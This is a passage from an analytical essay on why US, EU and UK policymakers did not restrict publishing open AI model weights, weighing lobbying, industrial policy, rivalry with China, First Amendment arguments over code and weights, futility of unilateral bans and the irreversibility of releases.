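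Closed developers lobbied too. O'Brien (2023) reported in December, just after Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance to promote "open science" in AI, that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying to make the rules work in their favour. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, accused large technology companies of using Senate forums in 2023 to push for licences that would shut out competitors. His firm would benefit from avoiding such licences. Philanthropists worried about AI risk also paid for policy work, including Open Philanthropy, which gave tens of millions of dollars to researchers at RAND, CNAS and other think tanks.

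By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that extra scrutiny could become regulatory capture. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026), more than five times what it spent in the first quarter of 2025. But the chief executives of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Alphabet had publicly supported open models (The Peak, *Top labs push back on open source AI*). The supporters of open models have much more money than their opponents, and government policy has so far mostly favored their position.

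Academic studies only partly support the suspicion of industry influence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. The experts gave informed opinions about AI policy in general, not evidence about a particular decision.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. The researchers found little support for the idea that industry controls what regulators know through public comments alone. They did not study whether agencies did what companies asked, and private meetings leave no record like these comments.

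Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that lobbying is a very important part of how the US government makes decisions, but he thought decisions in his area had mostly followed the facts. His main example was chip controls, which the government imposed despite Nvidia's objections. Former officials have a reason to believe that facts decided their policies, and Buchanan now advises Anthropic among other companies.

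Lobbying explains the outcomes in Europe less well. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google and Microsoft wanted the EU to regulate companies that build on models, not the models' developers. Mistral later took much the same position, so open and closed developers partly agreed, and neither group got everything it wanted. The UK has no open-weight developer as influential as Meta or Mistral, but it still did not restrict the publication of weights.

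Companies clearly influenced whose arguments officials heard, particularly in Washington. The claim that lobbying determined NTIA's recommendation is still conjecture. The case that it determined the Trump administration's policies is somewhat stronger, given a16z's access to the White House, but many of the administration's officials already opposed regulation.

### Helping domestic companies

All three governments wanted their own companies to compete, but that aim does not always favour open weights. The US has both leading closed developers and companies that publish weights, so it had good reason not to choose between them. The January 2025 export rule protected closed weights and exempted published ones. In 2026 the Trump administration left open-source models out of its new framework, and officials said they wanted both kinds of model to succeed, according to KEYT, an American broadcaster.

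American officials stated this motive openly. In NTIA's announcement of its 2024 report, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo linked "American leadership" to "embracing openness".

There is good evidence that EU policymakers wanted to protect young companies such as Mistral, and the final exemption suited the open models Mistral was publishing at the time.

The UK fits this pattern less well. Most British AI companies adapt models that others have trained, so ministers had an economic reason to promote open weights more actively than they did. They put more effort into AISI, which needed the cooperation of large developers of closed models to test models before release.

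### Rivalry with China

NTIA's 2024 report cited rivalry between countries as a reason both for and against open weights. Open weights could help rivals, but countries that could use good American models might not develop their own. NTIA didn't decide which effect was larger.

The Biden administration's export rule cited rivalry with China as a reason to guard closed weights. Six months later, Trump's AI Action Plan cited it as a reason to promote open ones. DeepSeek's release of R1 between the two may have contributed to the change, but the new administration would probably have favoured open weights without it, though perhaps less urgently. In July 2024, O'Brien reported that JD Vance, then Trump's running mate, had strongly supported open-source AI and accused big technology companies of seeking rules that would entrench them.

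The popularity of Chinese models has since strengthened the argument for promoting American ones. a16z reports that 80% of developers building with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones. Its study with the company OpenRouter found that open Chinese models accounted for up to 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025. a16z has a financial stake, but officials now make the same case. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports one example from August 2026.

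Rivalry with China has also become an argument against open weights again, this time against Chinese models. In July 2026 a senior White House official left open the possibility of executive action on China-related concerns about open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, Axios reported, although the US had no detailed safety standards yet. The US trade representative's office regards Chinese distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model) as intellectual property theft. Supporters of open models fear that this view could lead to restrictions on models whose developers did not copy anyone.

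Rivalry with China is therefore a strong explanation for what American officials have said since 2025, and a reasonable one for what they did. It explains little of European policy, because the EU's open-source provisions and the UK's 2023 advice have other aims and left most publication unrestricted before Chinese models caught up.

### Free speech and export law

Some opponents of restrictions argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech would prevent the US government from banning the publication of weights. They cited court cases about software.

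In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission under export rules. Bernstein sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in his favor. It agreed that the source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, but other courts have followed its reasoning.

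In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it. So even if code counts as speech, the government can sometimes restrict it because of what it does.

The Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla cited such cases when they warned NTIA that courts might object to export controls on published weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) likewise argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models.

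Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argued that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are instructions for a machine, and even a skilled engineer can't understand billions of numbers by looking at them. In his view, the fact that someone could learn from the weights by studying them isn't enough to make them speech. He borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the lock speech.

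Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are like scientific data, which the First Amendment may protect. He replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. He allows exceptions, since someone might publish weights to protest regulation, or a ban might interfere with people's right to use a model. He thinks the second exception rarely matters because most people use closed models or run models in the cloud, and so don't need the weights. That argument is less convincing for a user who needs a model that no company can alter or withdraw.

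The dispute over whether AI outputs are protected speech also affects that exception. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive AI outputs, and that developers make protected choices when they select training data and set up guardrails. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that models have no intentions, so their outputs aren't speech and users have no First Amendment right to receive them. If Barthold is right, a ban on weights would be harder to defend when it made some outputs unavailable.

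Legal opinion was still divided on how the First Amendment applied to AI regulation when NTIA reported. Paradis (2024) thought lawmakers' focus on AI models raised urgent free-speech questions, at least for language models. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called the free-speech objection to California's SB 1047 "quite weak", though its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) were still exploring the question in *Securing the Weights* in April 2026.

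Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights in general, and *Corley* suggests a narrow restriction might survive even if courts disagreed with him. A lawsuit could still delay a restriction for years, which matters when open models are only months behind closed ones.

Little evidence suggests that the First Amendment objection to restricting weights decided the policy. NTIA gave it one sentence among the drawbacks of restriction. Export law probably mattered more in January 2025, because it already excluded published technology, which made exempting open weights the easy option. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also defended the exemption on its merits, which suggests it would have made the same choice without the exclusion.

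Nobody had clear legal authority to stop a release. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said the US government had "very little control over what companies put out". He contrasted AI with nuclear technology and spaceflight, which the government had funded and could therefore shape. Congress could have created new powers, so the lack of authority explains officials' caution better than lawmakers' inaction.

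Legal obstacles also can't explain why the UK did less than the EU. Parliament isn't bound by the First Amendment and could have restricted publication, but ministers never introduced a bill to do so.

### The limits of acting alone

NTIA had warned that an American restriction would achieve little if other countries kept publishing capable models. Davidson told Axios that he wanted to harmonise the work with other countries studying the same issues.

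This argument was weaker in mid-2024, when many American open models still beat most foreign closed ones, so an American restriction would probably have delayed the spread of some capabilities. DeepSeek showed six months later that the delay might have been short. Chinese developers have since taken the lead in open weights, so a purely American ban would now achieve much less.

Blocking domestic access to Chinese models would not stop criminals abroad from using them, and it would hurt legitimate users. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

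The EU partly avoided the risk that its rules would be futile by regulating any developer that offers a model in its market. A British ban would have achieved the least, because the UK has a smaller market and few leading developers. Futility is therefore a plausible reason for the UK's decision to wait, but there is little direct evidence for it, since ministers in 2024 cited uncertainty instead.

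### Where irreversibility still shaped the rules

Officials accepted that nobody can recall published weights, and mostly treated this as a reason to prepare. This is partly why NTIA wanted to monitor closed models, the EU wanted early notice of large open-source ones, and the UK advised companies to take reversible steps first.

The US export rule went furthest in using irreversibility to justify binding restrictions, but it restricted only unpublished weights. The reason is probably partly political, since protecting a company's secrets from theft helps the company, while stopping it from publishing a model hurts the company and everyone who would have used the model.

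The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discussed both marginal risk and the irreversibility of releasing weights. The two concerns are compatible. An official can ask how much risk a model adds and also demand a larger margin of safety because nobody can undo the release. NTIA came close to this approach when it recommended setting thresholds in advance, but it did not explicitly allow for irreversibility. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer because it requires a developer's safeguards to suit the form of release.

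SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have gone further and prohibited the release of some dangerous models. Both houses of California's legislature passed it by large majorities, so the irreversibility argument, or at least general concern about catastrophic risk, had more support among elected politicians than the federal record suggests.
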